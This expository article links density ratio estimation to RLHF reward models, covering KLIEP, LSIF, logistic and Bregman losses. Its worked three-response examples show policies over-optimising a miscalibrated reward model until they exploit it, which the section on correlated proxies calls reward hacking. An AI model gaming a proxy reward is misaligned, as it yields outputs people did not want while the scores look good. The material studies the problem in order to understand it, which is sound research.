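# Density Ratio Estimation and the Errors of Reward Models

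## What reward models and density ratios are

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers fit it to human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. A density ratio is the probability of an outcome under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Statisticians need it when they use data from one population to draw conclusions about another, and they know a good deal about when their estimates of it fail. Under certain conditions, a reward model fitted in the usual way is the logarithm of a density ratio, so known failures of ratio estimation may explain known failures of reward models.

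### Training from human feedback

Right after pretraining, a language model only continues text. Given a quiz question, it may well produce more quiz questions, because that is what usually follows one in the training data (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned such a model, GPT-3, into the assistant InstructGPT in three steps, which later work has largely kept.

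1. Contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This gave the supervised model.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the pairs from some 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning then pushed the supervised model towards responses with high scores, with the reward model standing in for the contractors.

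The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses a and b it sets

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 means that a wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Read the other way, the gap is the log odds that people prefer a. Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

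L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where the average runs over labelled pairs, y_w is the response people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. A pair in the right order with a gap of 2 costs 0.13; the same gap in the wrong order costs 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons cannot fix the zero of the scale, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over several preference datasets. The preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, but this gap does not show that the responses in the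 first dataset were better.

The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally clear, each labeller would pick the more popular response with probability 0.84, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.6. Real pairs vary, but this gives a rough idea of the score gaps consistent with this much disagreement.

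In the last step developers do not simply maximise the score. They maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where π is the policy under training (the language model, seen as a distribution over responses), π_ref is a reference policy, normally the supervised model, and the averages run over prompts x and responses y from π. The KL divergence, defined below, measures how far π has moved, and β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty expressly to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A simpler method leaves the policy alone: sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling.

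Preference training is now used alongside rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Chang and colleagues run eight training stages in sequence and train against a learned reward model last, because such a reward is the easiest to game and a late stage leaves the policy less time to game it. They used an off-the-shelf reward model, so its labels cannot have been collected on responses from the policy it scored. The training distribution μ, on which people gave their preferences, therefore differs from the reference policy π_ref, although the two were close for InstructGPT and much of the theory treats them as the same.

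### The density ratio on three outcomes

Take a single prompt with three possible responses, and let q be the distribution over them before training and p the distribution after.

| Response | q | p | Density ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Training has made C five times as likely and A one fifth as likely. The ratio is not a probability distribution, as *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) notes, and here its values add up to 6.2. But for any p and q that share their outcomes, the ratio averages exactly one under q. Here that average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

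That property makes the ratio useful as an importance weight. If a statistician has samples from q but wants an average under p, weighting each sample by its ratio gives the right answer on average. C makes up a tenth of the sample, but each C now counts five times, so C makes up half the weighted total. The drawback is that half of the answer depends on a tenth of the data. In practice the ratio is usually unknown, so statisticians have to estimate it from samples of p and q, preferably without estimating each density first.

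Two summaries of the ratio recur throughout the subject. The KL divergence is the average log ratio under the numerator distribution, in units called nats:

KL(p‖q) = 0.1 × log 0.2 + 0.4 × log 1 + 0.5 × log 5 ≈ 0.64 nats.

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio under the denominator distribution, minus one:

χ²(p‖q) = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 1² + 0.1 × 5² − 1 = 1.92.

Both are zero when p and q are the same. Exchanging p and q generally changes the value, though not here, because p is q in reverse order. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, so 0.64 nats is about the divergence that results from picking the best of four samples.

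The two divergences treat large ratios very differently. The squared ratios average 2.92, and C alone contributes 2.5 of that. This number is also the average of p/q under p, which appears in the theory of learning from fixed datasets. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call it a coverage coefficient when p is a policy and q is the source of the labelled responses. The larger the coefficient, the more labels a learner needs to evaluate that policy well.

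Overlap is the extent to which p and q put probability on the same outcomes. If q gave C no probability, the ratio there would have no finite value, both divergences would be infinite, and no amount of data from q could help. This never quite happens with language models, because the softmax at the output gives every possible response some positive probability (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But a response with probability one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from 100,000 labelled pairs, so for fitting a reward model it might as well be impossible. A stricter measure of overlap is the largest ratio anywhere, which is 5 in the example. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses this measure to define how well a reference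 policy covers another policy.

### Overconfidence, exploitability and over-optimisation

People who work with reward models complain of several things at once, and the complaints are not equivalent.

A reward model is overconfident when its score gaps imply more certain preferences than people actually show. If 73% of people prefer B to A, the right gap is 1, and a model with a gap of 3 ranks the two correctly but overstates how much people agree. The scores that Chang and colleagues report suggest that such gaps are common. On one widely used dataset, the preferred responses outscored the rejected ones by 4.2 on average, and log odds of 4.2 imply about 98.5% agreement. Their data are not Ouyang's, so the comparison with 73% is only suggestive, but agreement that high would be surprising.

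Exploitability is how far optimisation can raise the proxy reward (the model's score) without a matching rise in the true reward (what the score should measure). It depends on which responses the model scores wrongly and whether a policy can find them. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated the gap between proxy and gold scores as the extent of exploitation.

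Over-optimisation is the stage of a training run in which the proxy reward is still rising but the true reward has stalled or begun to fall. Some authors use the word more narrowly. For example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, require a strict fall in the true reward. The wider sense seems more useful in practice, because a developer who keeps moving the policy further with no gain in true reward has already gone too far.

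A small calculation shows how these can differ. The three responses are the same as before, but C is rarer, so the training distribution, which is also the reference policy here, is (0.59, 0.40, 0.01). The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so it is exactly right on A and B and badly wrong on C. If developers collect labels on random pairs of responses, C appears in about 2% of the pairs, and the score gaps are perfectly calibrated on the other 98%. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, which gives the following.

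| β | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.99 | −0.14 | 1.95 | 27.7 |

At first the policy moves from A to B, which raises the true reward. By β = 1 the true reward has begun to fall, and at β = 0.5 more than half of the responses are C, the worst of the three. So a reward model can be calibrated on almost all of its training data and still be highly exploitable.

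Multiplying the true rewards by three gives the opposite case, with scores of 0, 3 and −3. This model is grossly overconfident on every pair, yet its ranking is perfect, and a policy that optimises it moves towards B and stays there. The proxy reward rises three times as fast as the true one, but only because the units differ. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy scores after their experiments to match the gold model's confidence. They could do this without changing their best-of-n results because rescaling cannot change which of n samples scores highest. With a KL penalty, however, overconfidence does affect the policy. Tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting β to a third, so the policy moves further from the reference policy than the developer intended. Whether this is harmful depends on which outputs it reaches.

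*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one example, a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. In the table above, the correlation is a fairly high 0.72 before optimisation. By this definition, the policy at β = 0.5 is reward hacking. The policy at β = 1 is already over-optimised, but it is not reward hacking because its true reward is still higher than the base policy's.

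This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones of the same kind. Researchers disagree about the cause. Lambert argues in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that the metric itself was never quite right. Huang and colleagues emphasize coverage, meaning that the labels do not extend to the responses the policy comes to write. They cite the finding that collecting new feedback during training reduces the problem. This suggests that coverage is at least a large part of the cause, since fresh labels of the same kind would do little for a metric that was wrong everywhere.

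### Two pairs of distributions

The responses that people preferred have one distribution, and those they rejected have another. When the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, one from each distribution, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are the log of the ratio of the preferred density to the rejected density. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) takes this result as its starting point. The reward model learns this log ratio, and overconfidence is an error in its size.

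The ratio π/μ, between the optimised policy π and the training distribution μ, measures how much more often the policy produces a response than it appeared in the labelled data, and so how heavily an error on that response now counts. The reward model does not estimate this ratio. Ackermann and colleagues treat over-optimisation as a shift from μ to π, and use the ratio to reweight the old labels.

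The two pairs also differ in how far apart their distributions are. Preferred and rejected responses come from the same dataset, and if the two groups are equal in size, no response can be more than twice as common among the preferred responses as in the data overall. The labels put no comparable limit on π/μ, which reaches 53 for response C in the last row of the table. A theory of how ratio estimates fail therefore has different implications for the two pairs, and it remains to be seen how much of the trouble with reward models comes from each.

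## How a density ratio is estimated from samples

In practice, we usually have a sample from each of p and q but no formula for either distribution. The three-outcome example gave the probabilities in a table, but in real problems the outcomes may be patient records or paragraphs of text. Most of these appear once or never, so we can't estimate their probabilities by counting. The methods below therefore fit a function w(x) to the true ratio w*(x) = p(x)/q(x), using only averages over the two samples. We use w for the ratio because r denotes rewards.

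### Two densities and a division

Estimating p from one sample and q from the other, then dividing, is the obvious method, but density estimation is hard in many dimensions (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008, *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*). The usual tool, a kernel density estimator, places a small bump on every sample point and adds the bumps up. The number of samples it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Dividing by an estimated quantity can also magnify any error already there (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011, *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*).

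Response C has probability 0.5 under p and 0.1 under q, so the true ratio is 5. A sample of 100 responses from q contains about ten copies of C, give or take three. Even if p(C) is known exactly, seven copies give an estimated ratio of 7.1, and thirteen give 3.8. If q(C) were 0.01, the sample would contain no copies of C 37% of the time, and the estimate would then be infinite. Dividing by an estimate of q causes the largest errors where q is small, which is also where the ratio tends to be large.

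Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing can also mean solving a much harder problem than necessary. One of Sugiyama and colleagues' test problems uses two normal distributions in d dimensions with the same spread, whose means differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. Each density depends on all d coordinates, but their ratio, exp(x₁ − ½), depends only on the first. A two-step method still has to learn how each density depends on the other d − 1 coordinates, even though that dependence cancels in the ratio.

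Estimating the ratio directly, without estimating the two densities, helps only if the model of the ratio is restricted so that neighbouring outcomes share information. If the model has a separate free value for every outcome, the direct methods below return each outcome's frequency in one sample divided by its frequency in the other, which is the two-step estimate. With a restricted model, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how well the restriction suits the true ratio.

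### Matching averages

All the direct methods rest on the identity behind importance weighting. For any function g,

E_q[ w*(x) g(x) ] = E_p[ g(x) ].

Both sides are averages that samples can approximate, so one can look for a w that makes them agree.

Matching the averages of a few functions under p is not enough to determine the density ratio. If we number the outcomes A, B and C as z = 1, 2 and 3, weighting q by the true ratios 0.2, 1 and 5 gives the correct mean of z under p, which is 2.4. The true ratios also average one under q. The ratios 0, 1.5 and 4 meet both conditions too.

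Kernel mean matching deals with this by matching infinitely many functions at once. It uses a kernel, typically K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which measures how close two points are, and minimises

‖ E_q[ w(x) K(x, ·) ] − E_p[ K(x, ·) ] ‖².

For a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only at the true ratio. Replacing the exact averages with sample averages gives a quadratic programme whose solution is one weight for each sample point from q. The estimate converges to the true ratio as the number of samples grows. The method's weakness is that the kernel width σ must be chosen. In their review *Density Ratio Estimation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori report no known method for choosing it and find no strong justification for the popular use of the median distance between samples.

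### KLIEP: fitting the numerator distribution

If w is close to the true ratio, then w(x)q(x) is close to p(x). The Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, or KLIEP, which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in their 2008 paper, measures that closeness with the KL divergence:

KL( p ‖ wq ) = E_p[ log( p(x)/q(x) ) ] − E_p[ log w(x) ].

The first term does not involve w. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average of log w under p, and neither density needs to be known. Without a constraint one could raise that average for ever by making w large everywhere. But wq has to be a probability distribution, so w must average one under q. With n_p samples from p and n_q from q, the procedure is:

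maximise (1/n_p) Σ log w(x_i) over the sample from p,

subject to (1/n_q) Σ w(x_j) = 1 over the sample from q, and w ≥ 0.

Sugiyama and colleagues model w as a sum of Gaussian bumps with non-negative coefficients, which makes the fitting problem convex, so any local optimum is global. They centre the bumps on sample points from p, because the ratio tends to be large where p is dense, and a function needs more bumps where it is large. They hold out part of the sample from p and choose the bump width that gives the highest average log w on it. They don't split the sample from q, which helps when it is small.

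They illustrate the method with a one-dimensional example. Both distributions are normal: q has mean 1 and standard deviation ½, and p has mean 2 and standard deviation ¼. There are 200 samples from q and 1,000 from p. The true ratio peaks at about 29, near x = 2.33, and on average fewer than one of the 200 samples from q lies beyond that peak. Narrow bumps gave an estimate that fluctuated wildly and wide ones flattened the peak, but the width chosen by cross-validation gave a reasonably good estimate.

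### LSIF and uLSIF: fitting the ratio by least squares

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, start from the squared error between w and the true ratio. Expanding the square gives

½ E_q[ (w − w*)² ] = ½ E_q[ w² ] − E_q[ w w* ] + ½ E_q[ w*² ].

The last term is a constant. The middle term contains the unknown ratio, but by the identity above it equals E_p[w]. That leaves

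J(w) = ½ E_q[ w² ] − E_p[ w ],

which needs only samples. If w is a weighted sum of basis functions, w(x) = Σ α_k φ_k(x), this becomes

J(α) = ½ αᵀHα − hᵀα, where H_kl = E_q[ φ_k φ_l ] and h_k = E_p[ φ_k ].

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises J plus a penalty λ Σ α_k, with every coefficient at or above zero. Kanamori and colleagues devised an algorithm that tracks the solution as λ changes, but in their experiments it proved numerically unstable, because small errors built up along the path. They therefore dropped the restriction on signs and made the penalty quadratic. The minimum is then the solution of a set of linear equations,

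α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

after which they replace any negative coefficient with zero. This is unconstrained LSIF, or uLSIF. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which normally requires a new fit for every omitted point, costs about as much as a single fit here. Kanamori and colleagues found uLSIF about as accurate as the best existing method, and faster.

Unlike KLIEP, LSIF does not force w to average one under q. When the model is wrong, the average of the estimate can differ noticeably from one.

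### Classification: reading the ratio off the odds

Another approach uses an ordinary classifier. Pool the two samples, label each point with the distribution it came from, and train the classifier to tell them apart. Let s be the share of the pool that came from p, m(x) the density of the pooled data, and c(x) the probability that a pooled point at x came from p. Bayes' rule gives

p(x) = c(x) m(x) / s and q(x) = (1 − c(x)) m(x) / (1 − s).

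Dividing one by the other removes m(x):

p(x)/q(x) = [ (1 − s) / s ] × [ c(x) / (1 − c(x)) ].

The first factor is n_q/n_p. The second is the odds that the point came from p, which we compute from the classifier's estimate of c(x). With 1,000 samples from p and 200 from q, the pool contains about 500 copies of C from p and 20 from q. The odds are 500/20 = 25, and multiplying by 200/1,000 recovers the ratio of 5.

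Logistic regression is the usual choice of classifier. It makes the log odds a weighted sum of features ψ(x), so the ratio estimate is

w(x) = (n_q/n_p) exp( θᵀψ(x) ),

which is always positive. With samples of equal size, the training loss is

E_q[ log(1 + w) ] + E_p[ log(1 + 1/w) ].

This method is practical because it works with any software for probabilistic classification, and standard cross-validation can choose the features. But it needs accurate probabilities, which a classifier may not give even when its labels are accurate. For example, two classifiers might correctly label a point as coming from p, one with a probability of 99% and the other with 99.9%. The first implies odds of 99 and the second implies odds of 999, so their ratios differ about tenfold. This problem becomes severe when p and q are far apart.

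Of all these estimators, this one is closest to reward model training, since the Bradley–Terry loss is also a logistic regression.

### One family of losses

The losses for LSIF, KLIEP and logistic classification look unrelated, but Sugiyama and colleagues showed in their 2011 paper that a single construction produces all of them. Take a convex function f and draw its tangent at w. The height of the curve above that tangent at w* is the Bregman divergence,

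B_f(w*, w) = f(w*) − f(w) − f′(w)(w* − w).

It is never negative, and if f is strictly convex it is zero only when w = w*. To get a loss, average it under q. The term f(w*) does not depend on w, and the identity turns the average of f′(w)w* under q into an average of f′(w) under p. What remains is

L_f(w) = E_q[ f′(w)w − f(w) ] − E_p[ f′(w) ].

Different choices of f now give the different methods.

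| Method | f(t) | Loss, up to a constant | f″(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | (t − 1)²/2 | ½ E_q[w²] − E_p[w] | 1 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_q[w] − E_p[log w] | 1/t |
| Logistic | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_q[log(1 + w)] + E_p[log(1 + 1/w)] | 1/(t(1 + t)) |

In the KLIEP row, the term E_q[w] replaces the constraint that w must average one under q. If the model can scale w freely, the best scale satisfies that constraint, so the two versions agree. Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, list kernel mean matching under the same f as LSIF. They also credit Menon and Ong (2016) with showing, from the Bregman perspective, that estimating class probabilities and estimating density ratios are equivalent problems. The training loss in the classifier method is therefore already a measure of error in the ratio.

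The methods differ in f″(t), shown in the last column of the table. The Bregman divergence between w and w* is the integral of f″(t)·|w* − t| over the values of t between them, so f″(t) is the weight given to errors at ratios near t. LSIF gives errors the same weight at every ratio. In KLIEP, an error near a ratio of 5 gets 1/25 the weight of an equal error near 0.2, and in logistic regression it gets 1/125 the weight.

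### The same model under three losses

These penalties do not matter if the model contains the true ratio. The ratios in the example are 0.2, 1 and 5, each five times the one before. The model w = exp(a + bz), the usual logistic form, matches them exactly when b = log 5 and a = −2 log 5. Every Bregman loss is smallest at the true ratio, so with enough data every method recovers it.

Now take the one-parameter model w = θz. It cannot be right, because it always makes C's ratio three times A's, while the true factor is 25. Suppose the samples are so large that all the averages are exact.

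The LSIF loss is ½θ²·E_q[z²] − θ·E_p[z]. Here E_q[z²] = 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.0 and E_p[z] = 2.4, so the loss is smallest at θ = 2.4/3.0 = 0.80.

For KLIEP the constraint says that θ·E_q[z] = 1.6θ must equal one. This gives θ = 0.625 and leaves nothing to maximise.

For logistic regression, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

0.6 × θ/(1 + θ) + 0.8 × 2θ/(1 + 2θ) + 0.6 × 3θ/(1 + 3θ) = 1,

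where 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 are the sums p + q for the three outcomes. The numerical solution is θ ≈ 0.54.

| | True ratio | LSIF | KLIEP | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| C | 5 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 1.63 |
| Average under q | 1 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mean squared error under q | 0 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

The true top ratio is 5, but the methods estimate it as 2.4, 1.9 or 1.6, and more data would not change these estimates. With only one parameter, a method can satisfy the identity E_q[w g] = E_p[g] for only one function g, which depends on the loss. Setting the derivative of L_f to zero shows that g is f″(w)·z. For LSIF, g is z, which gives C the most influence, and for KLIEP it is a constant. For logistic regression, g is proportional to 1/(1 + w), which is largest at A, so logistic regression is the most accurate method on A and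 B and the least accurate on C.

In this model, all three fits are multiples of z, so they differ only in scale, and rescaling the weights to average one would make them agree. With other models, the fits can also differ in shape. For example, w = 1 + b(z − 1.6) averages one under q for every b, but KLIEP makes C's ratio about 17 times A's, logistic regression makes it about 15 times A's, and LSIF reduces A's ratio to zero.

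One can also move along the family on purpose. Basu's power divergence, f(t) = (t^(1+λ) − t)/λ, gives KLIEP as λ approaches 0 and LSIF at λ = 1. For the model w = θz it yields

θ = E_p[ z^λ ] / E_q[ z^(1+λ) ].

At λ = 2 the estimate for C rises to 2.9, and as λ grows it approaches the correct value of 5. But the estimate for A also rises, towards 1.67, which is more than eight times the correct value. In a real sample, a large λ would also make the fit depend heavily on a few rare points.

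The choice of loss depends partly on how much one trusts the model. Sugiyama and colleagues cite a 1998 result of Qin that logistic regression has the smallest variance in large samples among a broad class of estimators, if the logistic model is correct and includes a constant term. They add that the model is usually wrong in practice, and that KLIEP's approach is preferable when it is. The example only partly supports this, because KLIEP has the smaller squared error but logistic regression is more accurate on the two outcomes that make up 90% of q. Which method is better depends on which errors matter.

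The choice of loss also affects language models. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bregman family to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The ratio being fitted is the probability that people prefer one response in a pair divided by the probability that they prefer the other. The standard method corresponds to the logistic loss. The paper proves that every loss in the family has the same optimal policy if the model is flexible enough, and shows that the choice of loss changes only how strongly each pair affects the parameter updates. Yet in the experiments, other members of the family beat the logistic loss on both the quality and the diversity of the responses. This difference would not have appeared if training had reached the shared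 optimum. Kim and colleagues attribute it to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation, but their results do not separate the two.

### Divergences as a by-product

The same losses also estimate how far apart p and q are. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function of the ratio, D_f(p‖q) = E_q[ f(p/q) ], with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. A convex function lies above all its tangents, so f(w*) ≥ f(w) + f′(w)(w* − w) for any w. Averaging both sides under q gives a lower bound:

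D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p[ f′(w) ] − E_q[ f′(w)w − f(w) ].

The right-hand side is the Bregman loss with its sign reversed, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the bound. The bound equals the true divergence exactly when w is the true ratio. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan used this principle in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008) to estimate the divergence and the ratio together by solving a single convex problem. Kitazawa (2024) reports in *Bounds on $L_p$ Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* that losses of this type are now a standard choice for estimating ratios with neural networks.

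In the example, the LSIF fit with θ = 0.80 gives a lower bound of 0.92 on the chi-squared divergence, whose true value is 1.92. The shortfall of 1.00 is the mean squared error in the table. The KLIEP fit gives a lower bound of 0.36 nats on the KL divergence, whose true value is 0.64. A misspecified ratio model therefore makes two distributions look closer than they are, at least when the averages are exact. With finite samples, a flexible network can also make them look farther apart than they are, by driving the training loss far below that of the true ratio. Kato and Teshima call this train-loss hacking.

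### Guarantees and the bounded ratio

In their convergence proofs for KLIEP, Sugiyama and colleagues assume that there are constants η₀ and η₁ with

0 < η₀ ≤ p(x)/q(x) ≤ η₁

wherever p and q put probability. In the example these constants could be 0.2 and 5. With a fixed set of basis functions, the estimate then approaches the best ratio in the model at the rate n^(−1/2), where n is the size of each sample, so halving the error takes four times the data. For the model w = θz this means fast convergence to 0.625, which is still the wrong answer.

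For the estimate to converge to the true ratio, the model must become richer as the sample grows. If the model can approximate the true ratio closely enough, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2+γ)), where γ lies between 0 and 2 and is larger for richer models. When γ is near 2, halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data. The error here is the Hellinger distance, the square root of E_q[ (√w − √w*)² ], which penalizes mistakes on large ratios only lightly. Before weighting by q, estimating a ratio of 5 as 1.88 adds 9.8 to the squared error but only 0.75 to the squared Hellinger distance. An estimate can therefore have a small Hellinger distance and still be poor on the outcomes with the largest ratios.

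For LSIF, Kanamori and colleagues derive how much the expected loss exceeds the lowest loss the model can reach. The excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n_q, and its size depends on how much the products of the fitted ratio and the basis functions vary under q. For the model w = θz without a penalty, their formula gives an excess of 0.64/n_q. With 100 samples from q that is 0.0064, while the error from the model's wrong shape is 0.5, so nearly all of the error would remain with any amount of data. The theorem also requires n_p to grow faster than the square of n_q. This condition applies in the limit and doesn't prescribe a sample size, but their own illustration uses 200 samples from q and 1,000 from p, far fewer than the square of 200, which is 40,000.

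Kitazawa gives error bounds for a broad class of smooth estimators, with any f-divergence as the loss. The bounds require that the outcomes fill a region of limited size and that the log ratio change at a limited rate across it, which together imply a bounded ratio. Even so, the error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the size of the smaller sample and d is the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times the data. The upper bound also contains an average of a high power of the ratio (the fourth power for root-mean-square error), so a few very large ratios can make the bound too loose to be useful. KLIEP's faster rates are consistent with this slow rate because they depend on the model being able to approximate the true ratio well.

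Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan also need bounds on the ratio for their convergence rates, and Kato and Teshima assume an upper bound for their neural-network method. These bounds are easy to violate, and each of the two normal test problems that Sugiyama and colleagues use violates at least one of them. In one problem, the ratio exp(x₁ − ½) has no upper bound. In the other, which is one-dimensional, the ratio falls towards zero in both directions. KLIEP still gave reasonable estimates in the one-dimensional problem, so a method can still work in the region where the samples lie when a bound is violated.

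The assumption can hold for language models and still be of little use. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and since none has probability zero, the ratio between two policies has a maximum. But that maximum may be extremely large. The convergence rates leave out constants that depend on η₀ and η₁, so the theorem for KLIEP applies to a ratio bounded by a billion just as it does to one bounded by 5, even though an accurate estimate of the first may require far more samples than anyone could collect.

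## In what sense a reward model is a density ratio

A reward model can be called a density ratio in three senses. A classifier of good and bad responses, a score fitted to comparisons, and a policy trained with a KL penalty each give the log of a density ratio, but each ratio is between a different pair of distributions. Most of the examples below use one prompt with three responses, A, B and C, which have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely under the training distribution μ.

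### Good responses and bad ones

Suppose labellers see one response at a time and mark it good or bad. Let c(y) be the probability that response y gets a good mark, and s the overall share of good marks. Call the density of the good responses p⁺ and that of the bad ones p⁻. With these as the two samples, the classification method of ratio estimation applies, and taking the log of its formula gives

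log[ c(y)/(1 − c(y)) ] = log[ p⁺(y)/p⁻(y) ] + log[ s/(1 − s) ].

The left-hand side is the logit, the number a classifier computes before turning it into a probability. The identity holds as long as each response has some probability of a good mark, and it doesn't depend on any theory of preference.

A change in μ affects only the constant. Suppose A, B and C get good marks 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. With equal numbers of each, C's odds of a good mark are 4, and its p⁺/p⁻ is also 4. If A makes up 60% of the data, B 30% and C 10%, C's ratio rises to 7.4, and all three ratios rise by the same factor of 1.86.

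### A pair and its mirror image

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and the dataset lists the winner of each one first. Let m(a, b) be the probability of drawing a and b in either order. The record (a, b) then has probability D(a, b) = m(a, b) · P(a beats b), and the swapped record has probability D(b, a) = m(a, b) · P(b beats a). Division removes m:

D(a, b)/D(b, a) = P(a beats b)/P(b beats a) = e^(r(a) − r(b)).

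The last step follows from the Bradley–Terry model, so a score difference is a log density ratio between the records as collected and the same records with winner and loser swapped. In the example, C beats A 88% of the time, so the record (C, A) is 7.4 times as common as (A, C), and the score difference is log 7.4, or 2.

The training loss also matches that of logistic ratio estimation, with one dataset supplying both samples. The records are the sample from p, the swapped records are the sample from q, and w(a, b) = e^(r(a) − r(b)) is the model of the ratio. Swapping a and b turns w into 1/w, so the two terms of the logistic loss, E_p[log(1 + 1/w)] and E_q[log(1 + w)], are equal, and each is the Bradley–Terry loss. The distributions p and q overlap poorly only where labellers almost always agree.

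### The trained policy and its reference

The third identity comes from the KL-penalised objective, E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref). For a prompt x, define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) and π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. So π* is the optimal policy, and the reward is β times the log of the density ratio of π* to the reference policy, plus a constant for each prompt.

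*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a training method, DPO. When the formula for r goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, log Z(x) cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains contains only the policy:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ].

In the example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference, Z is 3.70 and π* assigns probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to A, B and C. The log ratios are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69, and adding log Z = 1.31 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

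This identity holds for any reward function with a finite Z, however bad. Even random scores are a log ratio between the policy that optimises them and the reference policy. Evidence about what people want comes only from the labels, through the pair identity.

A score determines a density ratio even though comparisons don't fix the zero of its scale, because a density ratio must average one under its denominator. Adding 10 to every score multiplies e^(r/β) and Z by the same factor, so π* doesn't change. *Direct Preference Optimization* states as a theorem that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and that each family of such rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

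The constant Z, which DPO never has to compute, can be hard to estimate from samples because a single rare response can supply much of its value. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, response C had a reference probability of 1% and a mistaken score of 3, and at β = 0.5 it supplied 53% of Z. A sample that missed C would put Z at about half its true value.

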